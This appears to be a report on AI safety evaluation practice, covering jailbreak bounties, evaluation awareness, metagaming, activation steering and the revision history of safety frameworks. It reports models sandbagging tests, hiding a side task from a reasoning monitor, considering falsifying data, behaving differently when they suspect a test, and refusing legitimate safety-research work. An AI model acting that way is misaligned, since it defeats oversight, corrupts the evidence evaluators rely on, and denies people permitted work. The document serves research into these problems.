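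Filters also block harmless work. Much of the knowledge used to make a biological weapon is also used to make a vaccine, so a classifier that catches more attackers will usually stop more scientists and students too. Fable 5 passes blocked questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complains that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions triggers the switch. Tests of classifiers therefore have to count false alarms as well as missed attacks, just as tests of refusals do.

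Anthropic also runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. In the first bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers, participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of harmful requests. That version refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that refused far fewer, and someone found a universal jailbreak within about a week. The first bounty was good evidence that the first version was hard to break, but it tested only that version, and only with the people who took part.

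### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, according to its December 2025 report. It also found that these jailbreaks were getting harder to find, at least in some cases. AISI timed an expert looking for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The expert needed ten minutes and an already public method for the earlier system, but more than seven hours and a new method for the later one.

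The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The arithmetic is right, but two systems are not enough to measure a trend, and AISI stresses that progress has been uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some equally recent systems.

A developer can also protect a model well against one danger and poorly against others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) says his team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes improvements in safeguards to effort and investment. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so a developer can't count on safeguards improving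 just because its models become more capable.

Seven hours of expert work is a bigger obstacle for some attackers than for others. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for skilled work, the expert's time would have cost $25 for the first system and a little over $1,000 for the second. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer, so the second system may well stop the people covered by the known-weapons threshold. The novel-weapons threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars, which could hire the expert. Anthropic's policy accounts for this by recommending that, at this higher threshold, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably.

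The time it takes to repair a safeguard matters too. Suppose an attacker works without a break, needs seven hours to find each new jailbreak, and can use it for a day before the developer blocks it. The attacker would have a working jailbreak about 77% of the time. If finding one took 70 hours, the figure would fall to about 26%. If the developer blocked each one within an hour, the seven-hour attacker would have one about 13% of the time. Real attackers also risk losing their accounts, but they can share the jailbreaks they find, so one person's seven hours of work may be enough for many others.

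A safeguard can be useful even though experts keep breaking it. AISI describes the benefit as an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability appearing and attackers being able to use it cheaply, when governments and other defenders can prepare. The buffer ends when someone releases a similar model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards. In late 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. The laboratory trial took almost eight months from first session to publication, so open models may have roughly matched the ones in the trial by the time the results came out.

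Stealing the model's weights would also get around the classifiers, so the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak does not measure this risk. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance through such theft, but it does not think such attackers are currently making this a priority.

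### Outsiders may know attacks that the developer doesn't

Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its policy that it wants its internal red-teaming to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. This aim is part of its plan for AI that can automate research, but it covers the safeguards on released models generally, including those against chemical and biological misuse. The aim implies that outsiders may know attacks that Anthropic's staff have not found. Anthropic also says in the policy that it cannot make guarantees about known weapons when attackers continually adapt.

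A jailbreak reported through a bounty a month after release helps protect the next model, but the current one has already been on sale for a month. Running the bounty before release avoids some of this delay, but it shows the unreleased model to more people.

Reaching the aim would still leave gaps. If the internal team finds 20 jailbreaks and bounty participants find 15, 10 of which the internal team also found, then the team has missed five that outsiders know. The team could also find more only because fewer people joined the bounty that year, or because the payments were too small to attract skilled participants. And someone who plans to use a jailbreak, or can sell it for more than the bounty pays, has a strong reason not to report it.

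## Models that recognise they are being tested

Testers worry that an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently during it than after release. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use.

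### From a cue to a changed answer

Suppose the teachers want to know whether the school's AI maths tutor would reveal one pupil's marks to another. They invent a pupil called Test Pupil, put a file named "confidential marks" in an otherwise empty folder, and have the pupil ask for it. The tutor may infer from the name and the empty folder that it is being tested. It may then guess what the teachers are testing and change its answer accordingly.

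The tutor may miss the cues, or it may recognise the test and answer as it would have anyway. It may also misjudge what is being tested. If it thinks the test is of how well it finds files, it may hand over marks that it would have withheld from a real pupil. We therefore can't infer from a high recognition rate how far a test result is off, or in which direction.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates cues in the environment from cues in the task. An obviously fake tool result is an environment cue. The task itself can also be suspicious. For example, few users ask a model to reduce another model's tendency to preserve itself, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the environment was. This suspicion undermines the test less if the same task also comes up in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there.

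To isolate the effect of the environment, the researchers summarised the tasks from real coding sessions by the institute's staff and ran them again in a simulated environment. Models that had to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones did little better than chance, and the best got 62% right. The same models easily picked out the institute's tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research, often explaining that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

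A model that recognises it is being tested might sandbag, or deliberately score low, in a capability evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Researchers still argue about why, since a model confused about its instructions could have done the same.

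In an alignment evaluation, the usual fear is that the model behaves better than it would in real use.

### Spoken and unspoken awareness

A model's awareness of being tested is spoken when it writes, in its reasoning or its reply, that it may be in a test. Spoken awareness is the easiest kind to measure because testers can search the text for it. They can look for unspoken awareness by asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, or by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing a reply.

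AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 over three working days, both searching the text and questioning the model. The model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. AISI found no sabotage. Anthropic published the awareness results in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
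|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentions testing without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The 80% comes from a test in which the model saw two conversations, one real and one simulated, and said which was the test, so guessing would have scored 50%. O'Brien, for example, misreads this as the model correctly identifying evaluations 80% of the time. Assuming the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew in 60% of the pairs, compared with 44% for Opus 4.5.

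When shown a single conversation, the model recognised a test 45.5% of the time. AISI's summary doesn't include how often it mistook a real conversation for a test, which we would need to know to interpret that figure. A model that labelled 45.5% of all conversations as tests at random would get the same score. But the scores on pairs also rose, which a habit of saying "test" can't explain, because one conversation in each pair was a test.

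Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests than its predecessor but mentioned them about a fifth as often. These two figures alone are not enough to conclude that the model was hiding what it knew, though Anthropic itself calls it "not consistently forthright about this awareness". A model may be able to recognise a test when asked without having considered the question earlier, just as someone asked whether a phone call was a prank may say yes without having suspected anything during the call.

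A separate experiment gives more reason not to rely on what a model leaves out of its reasoning. Anthropic instructed models to complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor that could read their reasoning. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Because the models were told to be secretive, this is evidence that they can hide a task, not that they are inclined to. Still, it means that a model's reasoning reveals less than it did one generation earlier.

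How often models mention being tested also depends heavily on the test. Souly and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, two or three times the rate in the table. They recorded no mentions from GPT-5, but they couldn't read its reasoning, so that zero means little. Opus 4.6 mentioned testing in 2.3% of AISI's conversations, while Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw high levels in its own tests of the same model.

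Two measures can disagree about whether models' awareness of being tested is rising. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on a later system card, reports that Anthropic found more spoken awareness in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos. Results from Petri, Anthropic's public testing tool, showed the opposite, and Anthropic seemed confident that those results were wrong.

### Metagaming

Until recently, models rarely said they were being tested. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, says his team at Apollo first saw this happen spontaneously in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that the share of alignment tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one part of its training.

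OpenAI was training o3 to solve problems at that stage and had not begun its safety training. The model had not practised on alignment tests, so it can't simply have memorised them. Its reasoning never mentioned alignment testing during capability tests, which suggests that it was responding to something in the alignment tests rather than repeating a phrase everywhere.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, re-examined this training run and found a broader habit. They call it metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, if that oversight isn't part of the scenario. For example, one model considered falsifying a survey and then wondered whether a hidden evaluation would compare its answers.

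This definition avoids having to decide what the model believes. In its reasoning, o3 often used "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably, or changed its conclusion partway through. It also increasingly used its own terms, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whatever might be judging it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, so a simple search for "test" would have missed many cases.

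Metagaming became more common during training in both alignment and capability tests. It also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives did affect it. In one test, o3 learned that scoring above a certain level would block its release, and it reasoned more about being evaluated as training went on. The researchers saw no such increase when they reversed the rule so that a low score would block release.

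More metagaming did not always change behaviour. In the survey test, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

The later safety training had mixed effects. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In the test where a high score blocked release, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

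A third test measured whether the model would falsify a log. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Punishing a model for such thoughts might teach it to avoid detection.

Training on scenarios that resemble tests can also make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on an online forum, Anthropic trained and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on very similar artificial scenarios. Over the later stages of training, the rate at which the model said it was being tested in those scenarios rose from 20% to 80%. A developer that finds a failure, trains the model on similar cases and then tests it on more of them may therefore be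 measuring how well the model recognises the scenario.

Metagaming seems much rarer in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These samples came from newer models and everyday tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the models recognising tests.

### Suppressing awareness inside the model

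Measuring whether a model is aware of being tested doesn't show whether that awareness changes its behaviour. To find out, researchers would like to run the same test twice, once with the model aware and once with it unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an early version of this experiment, in which Hua and colleagues (2025) altered a model's activations and made its behaviour in tests more like its behaviour in deployment.

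Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.6. Its researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, such as one saying that it was being tested in a simulated conversation and another saying that it was talking with a user. They recorded the activations for each prompt and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents "this is a test". They then ran the model through its usual alignment tests while subtracting a multiple of this vector from its activations. The scaled vector was about a tenth of the activations' typical size, roughly the most they could subtract before the model began to produce strange text.

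Any interference of this kind might change a model's behaviour, so the researchers also tried vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These had much less effect than the vector for testing. When the researchers suppressed that vector, Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less and misbehaved moderately more often. It misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 normally does, but less often than Sonnet 4.5 normally does. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests and obeying harmful instructions from the company deploying the model.

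Opus 4.6 may behave better when it recognises a test, which would make the ordinary results too favourable. Anthropic suggests another explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, since a request that looks like a trap often looks like an attack as well. Removing the suspicion would then make the model easier to fool than it would be in real use. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know how suspicious the model is when real users make the same harmful requests.

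Anthropic tried four vectors that it expected to represent awareness of being tested, and three of them had much smaller effects than the fourth. If the fourth also captured something else, such as general wariness, that could account for some of the change.

Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested left misbehaviour near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. It also made no significant difference to performance on two sets of biology questions, so there was no sign that the model had been holding back on them. These results are reassuring, but suppression didn't remove all awareness. Anthropic checked the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. The tested model had almost stopped saying that it was being tested, but the oracle still found unspoken awareness in a fairly high share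 of conversations.

That share may be too high. Anthropic sampled 50 points in each conversation and counted the model as aware if the oracle's output mentioned testing at any of them. If the oracle's output falsely mentioned testing at 2% of points, independently, it would flag about 64% of conversations in which the model had no awareness.

Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested modestly reduced the misbehaviour it saw. It believes Opus 4.6 would do only slightly worse on these tests if it were much less aware, and would still clearly beat the older Opus 4.1. The experiments support this for the tests Anthropic ran, but they can't show how a model with a hidden goal would behave, because nobody knows whether Opus 4.6 has one.

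### How much a pass should reassure us

The value of a pass depends on assessment reliability, which is the test's chance of catching a real problem. Suppose we estimate before testing that a model has a 5% chance of having hidden goals, and the test never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would have hidden goals, and a test with 90% reliability would catch 45 of them. The other five would pass along with the 950 harmless models, so about 0.5% of the 955 models that passed would have hidden goals.

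In general, if p is the probability before the test and r is the reliability, the probability after a pass is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

| Reliability of the test | Chance of hidden goals after a pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

Passing the best of these tests cuts the estimated probability that a model has hidden goals to about a tenth of what it was, while passing the worst barely changes it.

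A test can become much less effective when models recognise it. A hypothetical test might catch 90% of models with hidden goals when they don't recognise it, and none when they do. If 80% of such models recognise the test, it catches only 18% of them overall, and a model that passes has a 4.1% chance of having hidden goals.

Adding more tests may not help much either. Passing two independent tests, each with 50% reliability, would reduce the chance to 1.3%. But if the same models recognise both tests, the chance stays at 2.6%.

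Alexa Pan of Redwood Research argued in July 2026 that developers have only weak evidence about how reliable their assessments are. The obvious way to measure reliability is to count how many models with hidden goals a test catches, but nobody has a collection of models that developed such goals naturally. AISI had a smaller version of this problem when it used a language model as a judge to flag possible sabotage. Every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm, and Souly and colleagues found it hard to tune the judge without confirmed sabotage to check it against.

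Researchers can instead build problem models on purpose. Anthropic trained models to sabotage the company, then identified them using its automated audit and a human reviewer. The audit's scores alone were not enough, because some dangerous models scored much like models that were merely erratic. The result is evidence that the audit can catch a saboteur, but Anthropic calls these saboteurs overt, and a model that recognised audits and behaved well in them would be harder to catch.

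In an outside review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak and recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

*When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that to trust a test of behaviour, we need some reason to think the model isn't gaming it. Other tests of behaviour can't provide that reason, because the model could be gaming them too. It might come from experiments on activations, or from evidence that the model is too weak to plan such a deception. Anthropic relies partly on a version of the second argument. It thinks current models would be unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes writing down that they were doing so, but it expects sandbagging to become a larger concern with more capable models.

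### When models behave better in production

In one comparison that OpenAI described in late 2026, models that metagamed a lot respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. If models behaved better because they knew they were being tested, we would expect the opposite.

OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap is partly explained by what the model infers about a test's purpose. Suppose the tutor opens a folder and finds a warning not to change the files. If it infers that the teachers are testing whether it can finish a difficult job, it may treat the warning as another obstacle. With a real class, it doesn't make that inference and may simply follow the warning. Tests would then make the model look more dangerous than it is.

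OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in production. A test can be useful for ranking models even when its absolute figures are wrong. If three models ignore warnings in 12%, 8% and 4% of test cases and in 6%, 3% and 1% of real ones, a developer that picks the third chooses correctly. But if it releases only models that ignore fewer than 5% of warnings, it would wrongly block the second because of its test score.

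The result is good evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the size of the gap or the number of models, and the result concerns warnings, which come up often enough in real use for a company to count. Developers can't make the same comparison for a model's willingness to sabotage them, because they can't wait for enough real cases. Rankings of models could also be wrong if one model recognises tests much more often than another, as Opus 4.6 did compared with Opus 4.5.

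### Rebuilding realism for each generation

OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. More capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, made-up data and deliberately placed obstacles. According to AISI's figures, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of single test conversations as tests, while Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, recognised 45.5%.

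Making a test more realistic takes detailed work. Souly and colleagues inspected the traffic sent by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reconstruct its tools, instructions and pattern of requests. Sonnet 4.5 judged the resulting conversations less test-like than those from the standard version of Petri 74% of the time. For its own audits, Anthropic gave the model that runs the tests a library of real internal documents and transcripts, and used a filter to catch unrealistic behaviour by simulated users and tools.

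Testers can also start from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses this approach to bring models' awareness of being tested close to its level in production. However, OpenAI notes that simulated tool responses can still reveal the test.

AI models sometimes refuse to help with this work. When a user asked Opus 4.6 to write software that would disguise test prompts, it declined because the software would "defeat safety evaluations", although the purpose was to improve them. Anthropic examined the model's activations and concluded that it had mistaken the request for a harmful one. AISI found that Opus 4.5 refused safety research tasks in 60% of conversations and Opus 4.6 in 26%, so these refusals may be becoming less common.

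More realistic tests can't remove every cue that distinguishes testing from real use. A model could misbehave only after release by treating everything as a test until it encounters something testers could not fake. *When can we trust model evaluations?* gives an example from the researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only once it encounters the factors of RSA-2048. Nobody has factorised this 617-digit number, so testers can't put its factors in a test. No current model is known to follow such a rule, but a test of behaviour could not detect one that did.

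OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures in a model in limited internal use that testing missed because no test covered them. Evaluation awareness can leave a danger unmeasured even when a test for it exists. Apollo received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another version two days later. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but it saw so much verbalised awareness of being tested that it didn't think the results revealed much either way. Developing better experiments would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model in February.

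## How often safety frameworks are revised

A worrying test result changes what a developer does only if someone has decided how to respond to it, and developers write many of these decisions into their frontier safety frameworks. If a new danger emerges the day after a developer publishes its framework, there may be no rule for it until the next version. The update interval, the time between two versions, is therefore a rough guide to how long a new danger can go without a rule.

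### Versions and intervals

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have revised their frameworks at very different rates.

| Developer | Versions | Days between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nine, from 19 September 2023 to 8 July 2026 | 392, 167, 44, 286, 37, 27, 27, 43 |
| Google DeepMind | Four, dated 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026 | 263, 230, 207 |
| OpenAI | Two, dated 18 December 2023 and 15 April 2025 | 484 |

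The dates come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the list of versions on Google DeepMind's safety page, and OpenAI's documents, starting with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

OpenAI's April 2025 framework was 490 days old on 18 August 2026, when Constantin reported that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI was still using that version two weeks later, when it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dates back to 2023.

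If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 16-fold in 490 days and 3.2-fold in 207 days, the latest interval between Google DeepMind's revisions.

The intervals between Anthropic's framework revisions average 128 days, but none was close to that length. Five of the eight lasted 44 days or less, and the longest lasted more than a year.

### What Anthropic changed

A new version of a safety framework can add a danger to those it covers, move a threshold, change a procedure or only clarify the wording. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version, so we can sort the changes into these types.

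| Version | Date | Kind of change | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New danger, procedure | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; lengthens the testing interval |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Threshold | Adds a threshold for state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Safeguard requirement | Narrows the range of attackers that security must withstand |
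| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite | Separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Mostly clarification | Defines the AI research threshold more clearly |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Procedure | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, more say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold, procedure | Revises the novel-weapons threshold |
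| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Threshold, procedure | Revises the AI research threshold; changes the rules on redactions and report dates |

Anthropic does not attribute any of these changes to a new kind of attack. Where it discusses particular attacks, it explains why safeguards need to withstand less. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model, reasoning that these models had not reached harmful thresholds.

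In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The standard addresses a weapons threat that involves many people using an unprotected model, and Anthropic argued that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. That may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement only eight days before it first had to meet it, when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

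The clearest case of a new danger is in version 2.0, where Anthropic added AI research to its thresholds because models that speed up AI development could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can evaluate them. In the same revision, Anthropic downgraded a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. Reaching the level first set for this ability would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards, but Anthropic decided that the level didn't justify them. Reaching it would now lead only to more tests and faster preparation.

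Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework seems to have separated misalignment from AI research. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic handled misalignment through the AI research threshold, which required a case that the company had dealt with the most pressing misalignment risks. The current version has a separate entry for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, alongside entries for known weapons, novel weapons and automated research.

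None of the four versions after the rewrite added a danger to those the policy covers. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists the changes since its previous risk report under five headings: two thresholds, report dates, redactions and governance. The policy still has no threshold specifically for hacking, although three Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that year. Counting versions therefore overstates how well Anthropic's framework was keeping up in 2026 compared with 2024, when a single revision added a whole category of danger.

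### How OpenAI's list became shorter

Revisions can also remove risks from a framework. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead handle it through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The same revision introduced five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria help a company concentrate on the worst dangers, which is reasonable because staff who spread their time over twenty risks may test all of them badly. But requiring a risk to be measurable excludes dangers that nobody can measure yet, and new dangers are often hard to measure.

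OpenAI created research categories for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for its tracked categories. The first five were long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. The company said it was developing threat models and tests for them. Unlike the tracked categories, the research categories have no threshold that triggers safeguards.

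Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its own. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation and was written to meet legal requirements. Those requirements had probably changed more than the science of persuasion in the 408 days between OpenAI's two documents.

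*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time, found the second version's structure more sensible than the first's. It also praised the prominent treatment of misaligned models inside the company, which the first version had barely mentioned. But it objected that the sections on safeguards didn't specify how confident the company must be that they work. Vague requirements go out of date slowly because they contain few specifics that a new attack or model could contradict.

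### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has reworked its AI research threshold more often than any other. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in March 2025, rewrote it in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. The company says in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The February wording referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI improves or doubling how much researchers get done, which wouldn't necessarily double the pace. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning.

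It illustrates the definition with effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently developers use it. Suppose that computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9. Two normal years would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate of progress means growing by a factor of about 81 in one year, rather than 18.

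The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools double it again, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and in this case the trend might continue. That aim is reasonable, but the company in the example would already depend on AI for half its progress, and its pace would double as soon as the shortage ended.

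On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the threshold's new wording took effect. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the announcement appeared in an amendment to the company's share prospectus, and that Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the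 assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers the progress Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed.

If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took at least 118 days to say so. Revising the framework more often would not have helped, since the rule was a week old. The acceleration was hard to measure, because the confidence interval around METR's estimate includes values both above and below a doubling.

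Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers it if the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic has also promised that it will then delay development, if necessary, when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

### Why Anthropic tested less often

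A framework can also set how often a company tests its models. The first version of Anthropic's framework required comprehensive tests every three months. In October 2024 the company changed the interval to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. It had found that the three-month schedule made its teams spend time running tests when they could have been improving them.

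Anthropic's record from that first year supports the explanation. The company disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. Even so, some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 between tests three months apart and 2.8 between tests six months apart. But poor elicitation can hide more than that growth, even when the model was tested recently. A larger team might have managed tests that were both frequent and thorough, but six months was a defensible choice with the staff Anthropic had.

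Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If it determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

Tying tests to new models makes sense when models arrive at irregular times. The weakness is that the company decides which models count as "significantly" more capable. Four releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a large change without any of them qualifying for a test.

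OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, because it could improve its models more often than before, sometimes without a major new training run. It responded by building more automated tests, which staff can repeat with little effort, while experts continued their slower investigations. This lets a company test more often under the same framework.

### Estimating the backlog

We can use Little's law, a result from the study of queues, to estimate how many known problems are waiting for a new version of a safety framework at any time. The average number waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. If six customers an hour enter a shop and each stays ten minutes, the shop has one customer in it on average.

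For frameworks, the formula is

backlog = new categories per year × average wait in years

Suppose six new attack categories appear each year, a deliberately high figure given that the public catalogues suggest one to four new attack principles or surfaces. If the categories appear evenly between revisions and the next version covers all of them, each waits half the interval on average. The average backlog is then about 4 categories (6 × 245/365) with a 490-day interval and about 1.7 with a 207-day interval. At one to four new categories a year, it is 0.7 to 2.7 for the longer interval and 0.3 to 1.1 for the shorter one.

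When the intervals between revisions vary, half the average interval underestimates the average wait, because a new category is more likely to appear during a long interval than a short one. We therefore square each interval, add up the squares, and divide by twice the total number of days.

| Developer | Average interval | Average wait | Backlog at six a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 128 days | 132 days | 2.2 |
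| Google DeepMind | 233 days | 118 days | 1.9 |
| OpenAI | 484 days | 242 days | 4.0 |

Google DeepMind had a slightly smaller backlog than Anthropic, although it revised its framework only three times and Anthropic revised its own eight times. Google DeepMind's revisions were evenly spaced, while four of Anthropic's came within five months of its rewrite. A developer that wants to keep its backlog small should therefore avoid long gaps between revisions, since several small revisions in quick succession will do little to make up for a long gap.

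The calculation also assumes that each new version covers everything that was waiting, which is too generous, judging by Anthropic's changes. If we count only versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two that seem to have added a danger, the intervals become 392 and 497 days. The average wait rises to 225 days and the backlog to 3.7, almost the same as OpenAI's. The same correction might raise the figures for the other two companies.

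OpenAI's research categories are dangers that the company knew about but did not yet fully cover, so counting them gives a rough check on the estimated backlog. There were five in April 2025, close to the estimate of four, but the two figures count different things, and the estimate depends on an invented arrival rate. The size of a backlog also doesn't measure severity, since one missing category could matter more than the other three combined.

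### Frameworks, tests and filters

A good objection to all these comparisons is that a framework isn't supposed to list attacks. Suppose the school has a written policy that its AI maths tutor must not give full solutions. When pupils discover a new trick, the teachers add it to their tests and adjust the filter. The policy can stay the same for years because it describes what the school wants to prevent and leaves the methods to the staff. But if the policy doesn't mention pupils' marks, the teachers may never test whether the tutor reveals them.

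The update interval is therefore a poor measure of how quickly developers respond to new attacks, but a better measure of how quickly they respond to new dangers, which probably appear much less often. If one new danger appeared each year, the average backlog would be 0.7 dangers with a 490-day interval and 0.3 with a 207-day interval.

Putting too much detail in a framework can slow testing down. The first version of Anthropic's framework specified tests in advance, but the company dropped this approach in 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It had already replaced some placeholder tasks in a test of autonomy, and then found that its policy could be read as requiring it to revise the framework too.

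Filters can change faster still. In October 2024, Anthropic proposed retraining its classifiers on new jailbreaks and, if staff couldn't fix a weakness at once, adjusting the model's instructions in the meantime. Under these plans, the company wouldn't need a new framework to update its filters, but it called the plans non-binding and set no deadline for fixes, so it's unclear how long an update would take.

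Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated red-teaming system that the company compared with bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Over the same period, Anthropic published three versions of its safety framework, and the lists of changes don't mention jailbreaks. The company had set a goal of at least matching the bounty participants by January 2027, and on 6 October it declared the goal met, based on its own assessment.

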